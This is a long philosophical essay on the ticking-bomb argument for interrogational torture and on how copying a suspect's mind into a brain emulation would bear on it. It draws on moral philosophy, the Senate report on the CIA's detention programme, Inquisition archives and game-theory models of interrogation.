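# The ticking-bomb argument and the interrogation of copies of a suspect's mind

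## Copying a suspect's mind for interrogation

The ticking-bomb argument is a philosophical argument that torture is sometimes permissible. If a captive knows how to stop an imminent attack and refuses to talk, the argument goes, officials may torture him if nothing else will make him talk in time. With brain emulation, which does not yet exist for humans, officials could leave the captive alone and interrogate a software copy of his mind, as police do in "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of *Black Mirror*. They could then return the copy to its earlier state, so that it remembers nothing of the interrogation. Few published works discuss torture and emulation together, and most claims about the combination are inferences from one literature or the other.

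Suppose police have arrested a man who helped plant a bomb. The bomb will explode in six hours and puts 1,000 people at risk, and the man will not say where it is. The police have a scanner that records the structure of his brain without harming him, and a computer that can run the resulting model 100 times faster than a living brain. We will call this the standard case.

In six hours of clock time, the model would experience 600 hours, or 25 days. The police could use that time for one long interrogation or many short ones. A ten-hour interrogation would take six minutes of clock time, so a single machine could run 60 of them in a row before the bomb goes off, if scanning and reloading take negligible time. But a question that takes an officer ten seconds to speak would last almost 17 minutes for the model, so no human officer could hold the conversation. The interrogator would have to be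 software too, perhaps an emulated officer running at the same speed.

An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think, remember and act as that person would. The original is the man in the cell. The copy is the emulation that the police make from his scan, and it has his memories only up to the scan. After that, the two lead separate lives, and the copy may live through most of a month while the original spends an afternoon in custody. A run is one stretch of the copy's conscious life, from a saved state until someone stops it. A reset ends a run and starts another from the earlier saved state, so the copy remembers nothing of the run that ended.

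After a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote *Whole brain emulation*, a roadmap for the technology in which they already considered copyable brains and backup copies. According to the philosopher Anders Sandberg, quoted in the publisher's release *Can software suffer?* (2014), the procedure is to scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology, and run the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, its internal causal structure is essentially the same as the brain's.

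That last condition separates an emulation from an imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just as the diarist does, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none. Similarly, a chatbot trained on the suspect's messages could name a plausible address for the bomb, but it could not identify the right one unless he had written it down or left enough clues. An emulation could recall the address from the suspect's own memory, even if he had never written it down.

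### Pausing, deleting, restoring and editing

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that emulations "can be instantiated several times, stopped, deleted, restored from backups" and that this "confuses many ethical systems". Some of the confusion comes from treating these four operations as one.

To pause a copy, a technician stops the computation and saves its exact state. When the computation resumes, the copy continues the same thought. For the copy, no time has passed, and it could detect the pause only by checking an outside clock.

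To delete a copy, the technician removes its state from storage. This ends the copy's life unless an earlier state was saved, in which case the loss is the stretch of life since that save. Sandberg calls such losses "partial deaths" and suggests that they do not seem as bad as ordinary death, which permanently stops a person's experience and identity. His example is an emulation that risks its life, dies, and is restored from a backup without its latest memories. That emulation chose the risk, which makes the example gentler than the standard case.

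Restoring means loading an earlier saved state and running it, which doesn't end a run already under way. The police could load the state from just after the scan onto a second machine while the first run continued, and there would then be two copies with a shared past. A reset therefore also requires ending the first run. The police could easily overlook the separate decision of whether to keep that run's final state. If they delete it, nobody remembers undergoing the interrogation. If they only pause the run, a copy that remembers everything stays in storage, and another technician could wake it years later.

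Unlike restoring a copy from a saved file, editing its memory removes only one recollection and lets the same run continue. Editing would require knowing how this particular brain stores that memory, while restoring requires only the old file. An edited copy might also forget an interrogation but still feel the dread, whereas a restored copy starts from a state in which the interrogation has not yet happened.

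In the standard case, the police reset the copy but make no edits. After each ten-hour run, they reload the state they saved right after the scan. Every run, including the sixtieth, begins with a man who believes he has just come out of the scanner and cannot tell from memory how many runs came before.

### Brain emulation in December 2026

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to show synapses, the contacts between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Scientists have long had the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but have not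 managed to emulate its brain activity, as the doctoral student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fruit-fly neurons driving a simulated body that walks and grooms. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model cannot form memories. Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an AI model that the team will train on scans of roughly 100 people, not an emulation of any one of them. The Allen Institute, a research organisation, wrote in May 2026 that emulations of a whole fly or larval zebrafish brain could come in three to eight years and that a human one is likely a few decades away.

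The standard case requires a working human emulation, a harmless scan and a copy that runs at 100 times normal speed. Current methods of mapping synapses require a dead brain, which technicians fix with chemicals and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. Sandberg told Live Science that making a human emulation would probably destroy the original brain. If the scan killed the suspect, the case would be mainly about that killing rather than the torture of the copy. The speed would also be hard to reach, since Zanichelli and colleagues find that simulating a mammal-sized brain even in real time strains present computers, mainly because of limits on memory and on the connections between processors.

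### Two assumptions

The case assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copy is conscious and can suffer, and that it has the original's memories. If the copy is not conscious, the police are in effect searching a file. There may be objections to that, on grounds of privacy for instance, but nobody suffers, so there is no torture to justify. The ticking-bomb argument also does not apply to a copy that can suffer but lacks the original's memories, because it has nothing to disclose.

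Both are open to doubt. Several researchers interviewed by the McGovern Institute were sceptical about consciousness in a machine. Alan Jasanoff said that a complete map of the brain's neurons and their interactions would still not easily explain why we feel anything, and Caitlin Lienkaemper said that no theory of consciousness is developed enough for us to trust a measurement of it. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, leaves the question open and proposes a rule for acting under uncertainty. His principle of assuming the most is to treat an emulation as if it could have every mental property of the system it reproduces. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* explains that, for laboratory animals, this means mistreating the virtual animal would be as wrong as mistreating the real one. Sandberg told Live Science that a human emulation that is suffering "is as bad as a human suffering".

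The principle is a reason for caution but not evidence that emulations feel anything, which limits its force in an emergency. A police chief with 1,000 lives at stake could accept it for ordinary research and still argue that preventing probable deaths matters more than avoiding a merely possible harm to software. Assuming outright that the copy is conscious makes torture harder to defend, because the defender can no longer discount the copy's pain as doubtful.

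McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies and brains in the hope of later revival. They asked whether long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of synapses, rather than molecular detail. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed. If they are right, a scan that captured connections and their strengths would carry most of what the suspect remembers from past months and years. But the sample is small, and McKenzie and colleagues expect people in the field to be more optimistic than other scientists. The question also covered only long-term memory. A suspect who learned the bomb's location an hour before his arrest might not yet hold it in a form that such a scan would pick up, though the standard case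 assumes that he does.

*Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, a short statement on Nick Bostrom's website, holds that a being's moral status does not depend on how it came into existence, and that deliberate design does not reduce it. On this view, a conscious copy does not matter less because the police made it for interrogation. The statement adds that we have a moral reason to avoid starting a process now that will hurt someone who does not exist until later. Loading a saved state in order to torture whoever wakes up closely fits that description. The principles are not proofs, and someone who thinks that moral status depends on having a living body will not accept them. But that person is disputing either that the copy is conscious or that consciousness itself carries moral weight, and the copy's origin does not support either objection.

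### What counts as torture

Article 1 of the United Nations Convention against Torture, which the General Assembly adopted in 1984, defines torture as the deliberate infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering on a person. It must be done for a purpose such as getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing someone, or discriminating against them. A public official must also inflict the pain, instigate it, or consent or acquiesce to it. The definition excludes pain that comes only from lawful punishment.

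Most of this scenario fits the standard case of torture. The police are officials who act on purpose to get information, which makes it interrogational torture, the kind meant to make someone disclose what he knows. The copy has no physical body, but the definition covers both mental suffering and bodily pain, so it doesn't matter which of the two the copy feels. Whether a court would count the copy as a "person" is a legal question. The moral argument can use the word because it assumes that the copy is conscious and has a man's memories and character. Questioning a copy, lying to it or offering it a bargain is not torture unless doing so causes severe suffering.

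Live Science opened its article by asking whether hurting and killing an emulated mind could be ethical when someone can bring it back at will and erase its memory of the pain. The question combines copying and erasure, but each can happen without the other. The police could interrogate a copy for 25 days and then let it live on with its memories. Or they could torture the original and give him a drug, if one existed, that erased his memory of the last six hours.

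How does copying the suspect change the standard case? The copy who suffers remembers planning the attack but came into existence only after the arrest, and the police can question him in as many runs as their computers and the remaining time allow. And what does resetting change, if each run ends with nobody left who remembers going through it?

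## The ticking-bomb argument and its premises

Philosophers developed the ticking-bomb argument for captives like the original, and not for copies. They state it in different ways, and few of them list every assumption. Put together from their versions, it has five premises:

1. The captive has the information that would stop the attack (the knowledge premise).
2. Torture will produce that information in time (the efficacy premise).
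3. Nothing less harmful will produce it in time (the no-alternative premise).
4. The captive's part in the attack weakens his claim not to be harmed (the liability premise).
5. The harm prevented is far greater than the harm inflicted (the proportion premise).

Therefore, torturing this captive on this occasion is permissible.

The first three premises are factual claims, and one can be true while another is false. A captive may know where the bomb is but give a false address under torture, or he may be willing to give the true one in exchange for a lighter sentence. The other two premises, liability and proportion, are moral claims. Liability depends on what the captive has done, and proportion depends on how the harms compare.

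The conclusion covers a single act, but some defenders also say that the law should permit torture in cases like this one. The five premises do not establish this, because a law would also apply to every case that officials mistake for a ticking bomb, or pretend is one. Defenders of such a law have to show that it would do more good than harm across all the cases it would apply to.

### From Bentham to September 2001

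Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, wrote a version of the argument without a bomb. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, so Bentham thought torture was bad because it hurts, but justified if it prevented more suffering than it caused. In a manuscript of 27 May 1804, he supposed that criminals were at that moment inflicting pain as bad as torture on a hundred innocent people, and that the authorities held one man who knew where but refused to say. Bentham saw nothing humane in sparing that man and abandoning the hundred. He did not require certainty that the crime was under way, only a suspicion strong enough to justify an arrest for felony.

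Bentham's earlier example, from the late 1770s, was much weaker. Two men set fire to a house, one escapes, and the authorities torture the other until he names his accomplice. No one's life is necessarily in danger, there is no deadline, and the prisoner could name the wrong man. By 1804 Bentham had added a much larger harm, an emergency, and a way to check the answer, since rescuers would either find the victims or not. He was writing in the aftermath of the Irish Rebellion of 1798 and pointed to Ireland for real cases. He observed that officials there were already using such methods outside the law with little complaint, and he wanted the law to allow them.

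Bentham never published the manuscript, and scholars made his papers on torture public only in 1973. That same year, the political theorist Michael Walzer used a similar case to make a point about guilt. In *Political Action* (1973), he imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When the politician arrives in the colony's capital, he has to decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who "knows or probably knows" where the rebels have hidden several bombs in apartment buildings. The bombs will go off within 24 hours. The politician orders the torture even though he believes that torture is always wrong.

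Walzer thinks that such a politician may do exactly what he ought to do and still commit "a moral crime". This sounds like a contradiction, and utilitarians treat it as one. They say that if torture was the best choice, the politician has nothing to be guilty about, although feeling guilty may be useful because it stops politicians from breaking good rules too readily. Walzer replies that a politician who comes to believe this will stop feeling guilty, since he no longer thinks he did anything wrong. Walzer wants leaders who will give the order when they must, know that it was wrong, and bear some penalty for it.

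Walzer therefore accepts only part of the numbered argument's conclusion, because he thinks torture may be the right choice but does not become innocent. He also does not rely on the liability premise. In a footnote he leaves open whether the rebel leader even supported the bombing campaign, and adds that the man does not deserve torture whether or not he deserves punishment. Walzer's later work set a higher threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, under his account of "supreme emergency" leaders may override deep moral constraints only when something close to catastrophe threatens, whereas the politician in his 1973 example hopes to save hundreds of people. Under the later threshold, saving the 1,000 people in the standard case might not be enough to justify torture.

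The philosopher Henry Shue coined the term "interrogational torture", as Jeff McMahan notes in *Torture, Morality, and Law* (2006). In *Torture* (1978), Shue responded to the common argument that because killing is worse than torture and is sometimes justified, torture must sometimes be justified too. He argued that torture is worse than killing in combat in one respect, because an enemy soldier can fight back but a torturer's victim is already defenceless. Still, he accepted that interrogational torture might be justified in theory, unlike torture meant to terrorise other people, which he thought never could be.

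Shue then argued that the theoretical exception has almost no use, because interrogational torture nearly always has an element of terror and officials cannot be certain enough that they face a real ticking bomb. The UCLA Law Review essay *Heaven* says that Shue "locks this theoretical door with a practical key". He summed up his distrust of the example as "artificial cases make bad ethics", adapting the lawyers' saying that hard cases make bad law.

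After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the example moved from philosophy journals into politics. *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (Luban, 2005) reports a survey from that November in which 32% of Americans favoured torturing terror suspects. The law professor Alan Dershowitz, who wanted judges to issue torture warrants, asked audiences to raise their hands if they supported nonlethal torture in a ticking-bomb case, and said that virtually every hand went up. In the Washington Examiner's *The Truth about Torture*, the columnist Charles Krauthammer imagined that a terrorist had planted a nuclear bomb in New York that would kill a million people in an hour. He wrote that anyone with even "the slightest belief" that hurting the terrorist will get the information has "a moral duty" to do it.

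Krauthammer's version nearly drops the premise that torture will work and relies instead on the size of the bomb. It also makes torture a duty rather than merely permissible. According to Mayerfeld, a political theorist who defends the absolute ban on torture, people who want exceptions for fighting terrorism always appeal to a case of this kind. Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and politics, explains in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* that such cases are attractive because almost anyone will agree to torture when the question is posed this way, and can then no longer say they would never do it.

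### What would justify the act?

In *A Defense of Torture* (2005), Fritz Allhoff defends the conclusion about the single act by making the premises as strong as possible. In his example, the police are certain that the captive is responsible for the bomb and knows how to defuse it. They are also certain that he will not talk without torture, that under torture he will give the right details and nothing false, that they cannot get these details any other way, and that they can defuse the bomb once they have them.

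A utilitarian can then defend torture easily. Allhoff acknowledges that, besides causing the captive pain, torture may harm the interrogator, provoke more terrorism and distress the public. But he can adjust the example until the lives saved outweigh all of these harms. He sees nothing unfair in this, because at this stage he wants to show only that torture is permissible in some imaginable case.

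Allhoff also makes a more ambitious argument that does not depend on utilitarianism. If one of several moral theories must be correct, and each of them permits torture in this case, then torture is permissible even if we don't know which one is correct. He argues that a theory based on rights can permit it because torture would prevent more violations of rights than it would involve. A virtuous person would choose it as the less vicious of two bad options. People agreeing on rules out of self-interest would also allow it, since each of them is much more likely to be near a bomb than to plant one.

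The exception is Immanuel Kant's moral theory, which Allhoff accepts would forbid torture even here. He responds that a theory is implausible if it cannot accommodate our intuition about the ticking bomb. This will not persuade many of his opponents, because he is testing theories against an intuition that people who think torture is always wrong either do not share or have already decided not to trust.

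Another objection, which Seumas Miller raises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture*, is that utilitarianism permits too much. If only the total good matters, torturing a few innocent people might also be justified when it would save many lives. Luban goes further and asks why the police should not torture a suspect's child in front of him if that would make him talk. A utilitarian can answer that such methods would do more harm than good in the long run, and that is often true. But the answer depends on the figures, and we can choose figures for an example in which these methods do more good than harm.

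McMahan avoids this problem by basing the justification on liability. In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, he replaces the bomb with a smaller crime to show that the number of lives is not what matters most. A captured terrorist has ordered his subordinates to torture one innocent person at a secret location, which can be found only by torturing the terrorist more severely than the victim is being tortured. McMahan thinks this could still be permissible, because the terrorist has made it unavoidable that someone will be tortured, and in fairness it should be him.

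If McMahan is right, a defender who relies on liability does not need the proportion premise in the form given above, because the harm prevented need not be far greater than the harm inflicted. In his example, the harm prevented is smaller. A utilitarian can drop the liability premise and needs torture to do only slightly more good than harm. In McMahan's illustration, a utilitarian could endorse torturing one innocent person for 100 minutes to spare another innocent person 101 minutes of the same torture, if nothing else differed.

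A lesser-evil justification falls between these two. It allows officials to harm someone who has done nothing to lose his right not to be harmed, but only to prevent a much greater harm. The words "far greater" in the fifth premise come from this condition. If a copy cannot be blamed for the original's crime, McMahan's justification would not cover interrogating it, and its interrogators would need a lesser-evil or utilitarian argument instead.

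### One act and a general rule

Miller thinks torture has been justified at least once in practice. His example comes from John Blackler, a former police officer in New South Wales. On a very hot day, a man stole a car from a service station without noticing, at first, that a three-year-old was asleep in the back. He abandoned the car with the child still inside. When the police questioned him, they thought the child had about twenty minutes before death or brain damage. Security footage had shown someone matching his description taking the car, and he had property from it in his pockets, but he denied everything. The police appealed to his decency, offered him a lighter charge, and threatened him. Then they beat him until he told them where the car was. They found the child alive but badly dehydrated.

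The example fits the five premises quite well, though one life was at stake instead of thousands. It is also a counterexample to the critics' claim that such emergencies happen only in films. But the police left the beating out of their statements, and the court heard that the thief had volunteered the location. The officers knew when they decided to beat him that they could keep it secret. No court examined whether they were right to think that nothing else would work.

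Miller does not conclude that the law should permit what they did. He argues that a law has to cover many situations with one general rule, while a moral judgement can take account of all the details of a single case. A driver who speeds on an empty road in perfect conditions may endanger nobody and still owe the fine. Miller also mentions the shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy to survive. Even people who thought the killing excusable could support a conviction with a lighter sentence, and nobody proposed adding an exception for starving sailors to the law of murder.

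His other reason concerns the institutions that would carry out torture if the law permitted it. Police forces and armies would need torturers, people to train them and doctors to assist. Miller compares large institutions to ocean liners, which are slow to change direction. Once torturers are part of a police force, they will be very hard to remove and will influence how the rest of the force behaves.

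McMahan also wants an absolute legal ban, mainly because torturers have used their methods almost entirely against innocent people and for unjust ends. Any legal exception would give them a pretext. He argues that preventing unjust torture matters far more than legally protecting the rare official who tortures with good reason. He is even inclined to deny that official a necessity defence at trial, and suggests that the official should perhaps hope only for an excuse or a lenient sentence. Miller is more willing to let a court take necessity into account.

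Bentham had drawn the opposite conclusion from the fact that officials torture illegally. He thought that since they will do it anyway, it is hypocritical to condemn the same methods once a law provides for them. Dershowitz later made a similar argument for torture warrants. This reasoning works only if legal torture would replace secret torture rather than add to it. We cannot infer whether it would from the five premises, because they describe one captive and not the behaviour of a police force over twenty years.

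### Is the example misleading?

Shue's complaint about artificial cases developed into a general attack on using the ticking bomb to think about torture. In Luban's version of this attack, the example assumes knowledge that interrogators do not have, and it treats torture as a single decision when governments practise it through organisations.

Luban illustrates the first mistake with a real case of apparent success. In 1995, Philippine police tortured a bomb-maker and learned of a plot to blow up eleven airliners. They tortured him for weeks, so badly that they were surprised he survived. They did not know of any such plot when they began, so they could not have used it to justify their decision. As far as they knew, he might have had nothing to tell them. Luban says the real choice is between "the certainty of anguish and the mere possibility of learning something vital".

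Uncertainty alone does not rule out torture for a utilitarian. Luban points out that a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth ten lives on average, and asks whether that would justify torturing nine people. Suppose instead that 1,000 people are at risk, as in the standard case, and that there is an 80% chance that the police have the right man, a 50% chance that he would tell the truth under torture in time, and a 50% chance that no gentler method would work. If these chances are independent, there is a 20% chance that torture would save people whom gentler methods would not, which is worth 200 lives on average. That is more than enough to justify torture for a utilitarian who counts nothing else. Someone who relies on the suspect's liability will worry more about the 80% figure, because it leaves a one-in-five chance of torturing a man who had nothing to do with the bomb.

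The second mistake is to leave out the organisation that carries out the torture. Luban describes a group of Argentine interrogators who faced a real deadline. When a member of a terrorist cell had been missing for 48 hours, the others fled, so the interrogators had two days to make a captive talk. Many had qualms at first, but by the end of the Dirty War the qualms had gone, and young officers were abducting women to rape and torture. Luban writes that Israel's Supreme Court had accepted milder methods but reversed itself in 1999, by which time interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives.

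In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), Shue makes a similar division between idealisation and abstraction. Idealisation adds good features that real cases lack, such as a captive who is certainly the right man and answers promptly and truthfully. Abstraction removes bad features that real cases have, such as the organisation that must train torturers and keep them in practice. An author who does both is advising officials on the basis of a case much better than any they will meet.

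McMahan defends the example as "an entirely respectable philosophical tool", no different in kind from the other imaginary cases that philosophers use all the time. If we want to know whether a person's intentions affect the morality of his act, we can imagine two people who do the same thing with the same results but different intentions. Real events never match so neatly, and our feelings about the people involved interfere with our judgment.

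McMahan illustrates this with Albie Sachs, the South African judge and former anti-apartheid activist, who objects to imaginary cases and writes movingly about his own torture by the apartheid police. McMahan suggests that readers are responding to an innocent man in the hands of an unjust regime, and would respond the same way if the story were fiction. He would react quite differently if the victim were an apartheid jailer, beaten to make him reveal the location of the keys to tortured prisoners' cells, though he grants that the beating might still be wrong.

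McMahan also denies that uncertainty is a special problem for torture. A police officer who shoots a gunman might be wrong about the threat, but we do not conclude that the police may never shoot. McMahan accepts that the risk of error is usually much greater with torture, but he considers this a difference of degree. He adds that torturing a man who turns out not to be a terrorist is far worse than torturing a known terrorist over an attack that turns out not to exist, since the terrorist's past gave the police reason to fear one.

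McMahan seems right that an imaginary case, however unlikely, can refute the claim that torture is wrong in every possible circumstance. Allhoff says that his conditions are sufficient for torture to be permissible but not necessary, so we can't infer anything from the example about cases in which one of them fails. Luban's criticism applies to people who ignore that limit, as Krauthammer does when he requires only the slightest belief. But Allhoff writes in his abstract that his paper "paves the way" for justifying torture in the real world, which is the use of the example that Luban fears.

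McMahan and Luban both oppose legal torture, though McMahan thinks opponents would persuade more people if they admitted the rare exception. They disagree about whether we should think that exception through in advance. McMahan says we should, because an official may one day face a strong case for torture and will need to know how to judge it. Luban (2008), in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, replies that some acts ought to remain unthinkable, and that turning one into a puzzle makes it easier to consider. His worry is partly a prediction about people, and evidence that discussing the example makes them more willing to torture would strengthen it. The show of hands that Dershowitz reported is not such evidence, because he did not say how the same audiences would have voted beforehand.

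### How copying changes the dispute

These authors wrote about ordinary captives, not emulations, so what follows is inferred from their arguments. Copying might weaken one of Luban's two complaints by supplying some of the knowledge he says interrogators lack, but it would strengthen the other by making torture depend even more on an organisation.

The no-alternative premise shows how the first effect could work. The police can never be sure that another hour of patient questioning would have failed with a living captive, but a copy would let them learn much more about whether such methods work. They could spend the first three hours on 30 runs of ten hours each, trying a different approach in each run that does not hurt the copy, such as an offer of leniency, a family member's appeal, or a convincing story that his friends have already confessed. Luban accepts tricks of this sort as legitimate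 when the interrogation has a legitimate aim. If one of these approaches works, the police have the address and no reason to torture anybody.

If all 30 approaches fail, the police have three hours left and better evidence for the no-alternative premise than any interrogator has had before. A defender of torture could say that the example is no longer artificial, at least in this respect. A critic could reply that a 31st approach might still work, particularly if the same interrogator thought of the first 30. Both would be arguing about experimental results, whereas Allhoff stipulates the premise.

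The knowledge premise is harder to establish without undermining the case for torture. To confirm that the copy knows where the bomb is, the police might watch what it does when it believes it is free, or look for the memory in the emulation. But a test good enough to show that the copy knows the address may well reveal the address. A defender of torture would be helped most by a test that showed the copy knows something about the bomb's location without revealing what it knows. This is possible, since a person can show that he recognises a street without revealing which building matters, but it is a much narrower case than that of a captive who simply refuses to talk.

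Luban's second complaint is stronger when the police interrogate a copy. The Australian officers needed no special equipment or training to beat a car thief, which is why Miller can treat the beating as a single act outside any institution. To interrogate a copy, the police would need a scanner, fast computers, technicians, and probably an emulated officer to ask the questions, and someone would have to approve and pay for all of this before there was any bomb. The police could also use this equipment for harmless questioning, so buying it would not commit them to torture. But to learn in advance whether torturing a copy works, they would have to torture copies when nobody's life was at stake.

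## Whether a tortured copy would give reliable information

Without such trials, the police would have to judge from what torture has got out of human captives, which nobody knows precisely. In 2006 the Intelligence Science Board, an advisory panel to the US intelligence agencies, published *Educing Information*, a study of interrogation. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the board's admission that "there is little systematic knowledge available to tell us 'what works' in interrogation". Paulette Otis, a contributor to the study, concluded more firmly that pain does not elicit intelligence known to prevent greater harm. *Toward a Science of Torture?*, a law review article, reports no evidence that torture is more effective than lawful interrogation. We should expect such evidence to be missing even if torture is more effective, since no ethics committee would approve the experiment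 that could supply it. Most of the evidence we have comes from files that torturers kept about their own work.

### The CIA's detainees

Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence read more than six million pages of CIA documents and reviewed the cases of all 119 known detainees for the *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, explains in the foreword that staff did not interview CIA officials because a Justice Department investigation had put possible witnesses in legal jeopardy. They relied instead on interviews that the CIA's inspector general and oral history programme had already conducted.

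The CIA is known to have used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on 39 detainees. Seven of them gave no intelligence while in CIA custody, and several others made things up, including about the threats that worried the CIA most. The committee examined the 20 successes that the CIA cited most often and rejected its account of every one. In some cases, the success had no connection to anything the detainees said. In the rest, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before the coercion began.

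The other 32 detainees gave some intelligence, but we cannot tell from this what the torture contributed. Interrogators usually began the coercion as soon as a detainee arrived, so most cases have no earlier period to compare with. Abu Zubaydah, the first detainee in the programme, is an exception. After his capture in March 2002, FBI and CIA officers questioned him for two months, and the CIA issued 95 intelligence reports from what he told them in April and May. In June they put him in isolation, and nobody questioned him for 47 days. From 4 to 23 August, two contractors used the enhanced techniques on him almost around the clock. The CIA issued 91 reports from August and September, and the committee found that the type of information had hardly changed.

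A defender of the programme could reply that a captive's knowledge runs out, so the second figure might have been much lower without coercion. Report counts also don't measure how useful each report was. But the CIA had justified the coercion by the need to learn about the next attack on the United States and the operatives already there. Abu Zubaydah never provided this information. On the sixth day his interrogators informed headquarters that he probably didn't have it, and headquarters told them to continue. Officers at the site eventually concluded that he had been telling the truth.

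The knowledge premise of the ticking-bomb argument was false in this case, though headquarters was sure it was true. The two contractors still called the interrogation a success and recommended it as a template, because it had convinced them that the captive was hiding nothing. By that standard torture cannot fail, since it counts as a success whether the captive talks or has nothing to say.

The CIA rejected many of the committee's findings in a published response. Time reports that current and former officials credited the programme with much of the information that helped break up al-Qaeda's central leadership, and that Republican members of the committee issued a dissent of more than 100 pages. According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), the Republican members agreed with CIA director John Brennan, who had called the study a "prosecutor's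 brief".

The committee and the CIA disagreed, among other things, over how the agency found Osama bin Laden's courier. A radio transcript published by Human Rights First gives both versions. The committee said that a detainee called Ghul talked about the courier before anyone used harsh methods on him. The CIA replied that another detainee had named the courier earlier, but only after being subjected to such methods. Both statements could be true. Even if the CIA is right about the order, we do not know whether that detainee would have given the name without harsh treatment.

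### The Inquisition's prisoners

The best evidence that torture can produce true information comes from the archives of the Spanish Inquisition. Ron Hassner, a political scientist, studied these archives, including a manuscript on 1,046 suspects whose cases came before the Toledo tribunal from 1575 to 1610. *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a summary of his article, reports that the inquisitors tortured 123 of these suspects and that 29% of those tortured confessed. Every confession matched what the court already knew closely enough to lead to a conviction.

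Hassner compared witnesses' accounts with each other as well as with the court's own file. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020), witnesses under torture and witnesses who had not been tortured gave corresponding accounts of collaborators, places and events. This agreement is much better evidence than a confession alone, because it comes from different people with separate memories.

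The historian François Soyer (2017) is more sceptical. He describes the inquisitors' reasoning as circular, since they knew that torture was flawed but thought it necessary because it yielded the results they wanted. After months in a cell, a prisoner who knew which of his friends were also under arrest might guess what the court expected to hear. That worry applies more to the confessions than to the matching details about places and events, so Hassner's conclusion that torture sometimes works seems hard to dismiss.

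This evidence gives little help to the police in the standard case, though. The inquisitors might spend years building a case before torturing anyone, and they used torture to confirm what they had heard elsewhere because they did not trust it to produce anything new. The police need a new fact within six hours. Hassner writes in *Intelligence and Interrogation*, a summary of his work, that torture is slow, tends to give fragments even in the best conditions, and has never located a ticking bomb. The beating of the car thief in New South Wales comes close to a counterexample, but we know about that case partly because the beating worked.

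The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argues that extreme stress and lack of sleep impair the brain systems that people use to recall things accurately, so torture can damage the memory that the interrogator wants. Some of the CIA's records are consistent with this. At least five detainees had disturbing hallucinations during prolonged sleep deprivation, and Abu Zubaydah was at times too distressed to communicate.

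A faithful emulation would have the same weakness, because it reproduces the physiology that causes it. A reset would give the police a rested copy for each interrogation, but the stress would build up again as soon as they started hurting it.

### Why a captive who knows might stay silent

A captive who knows the answer and remembers it clearly still has to decide whether telling the truth will help him. *The economics of torture* (2009) is about a 2005 paper by the economist Roger Koppl, who argued that torture works only if interrogators can recognise the truth when they hear it and can convince the captive that they will then stop. He thought governments could not meet these conditions.

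In *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, the economists Baliga and Ely (2016) model the second condition mathematically. An interrogator holds a suspect who may or may not know something. In each period, the interrogator demands some information and tortures the suspect if he does not get it. He can check what he hears, so lying helps the suspect no more than silence. Torture harms the suspect, but it also has drawbacks for the interrogator, who may find it repugnant, fear prosecution or need the cell for someone else.

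If the interrogator could commit himself in advance, he would threaten a fixed amount of torture and promise none to a suspect who told him everything. A suspect who knew something would talk at once, and only ignorant suspects would suffer. But the interrogator decides again in every period, which causes two problems.

A suspect who reveals one true thing has proved that he is worth torturing for the rest, so the interrogator has no reason to keep his promise to stop. Baliga and Ely quote an al-Qaeda manual that warned members of this. If the suspect stays silent, he seems more likely to be ignorant as time passes, and the interrogator has less reason to carry out his threat to continue, so a knowing suspect can gain by behaving like an ignorant one. If *μ* is the probability that the suspect knows, and *q* is the probability that a knowing suspect would talk in this period, then silence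 lowers *μ* to *μ*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *μq*). For example, a suspect who seemed 60% likely to know, and had a 50% chance of talking if he did, is about 43% likely to know after one period of silence.

This limits how long the interrogator will go on. Let *h* be the harm that one period does to the suspect and *c* the burden it places on the interrogator. Baliga and Ely prove that the number of periods cannot exceed the largest *k* for which the sum of (1 − *μ*)*c*/(*jh* + *c*) from *j* = 1 to *k* is at most *μ*. If *μ* = 0.6 and *c* = *h*, the first five terms add up to 0.58 and the sixth takes the total past 0.6, so the limit is five periods, however much the suspect knows.

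The limit is higher when the interrogator values the information more than the suspect values keeping it, because the drawbacks of torture then count for less. Halving *c* in the example raises the limit from five periods to 19. With 1,000 lives at stake, the police might be willing to continue for a very long time.

Another of Baliga and Ely's results is a bigger problem for the ticking-bomb argument because it applies to a secret that is useless unless the captive reveals all of it. Their example is the combination that disarms a bomb, and a single address is much the same. In the last period before the explosion, the suspect can either give up the whole secret or endure one more period of torture. If he cares about the secret more than he fears that one period, he will endure it. The interrogator can foresee this, so he has no reason to torture the suspect in that period. That makes the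 period before it effectively the last one, and the same reasoning applies there and so on back to the beginning, so torture gains the interrogator nothing in this case.

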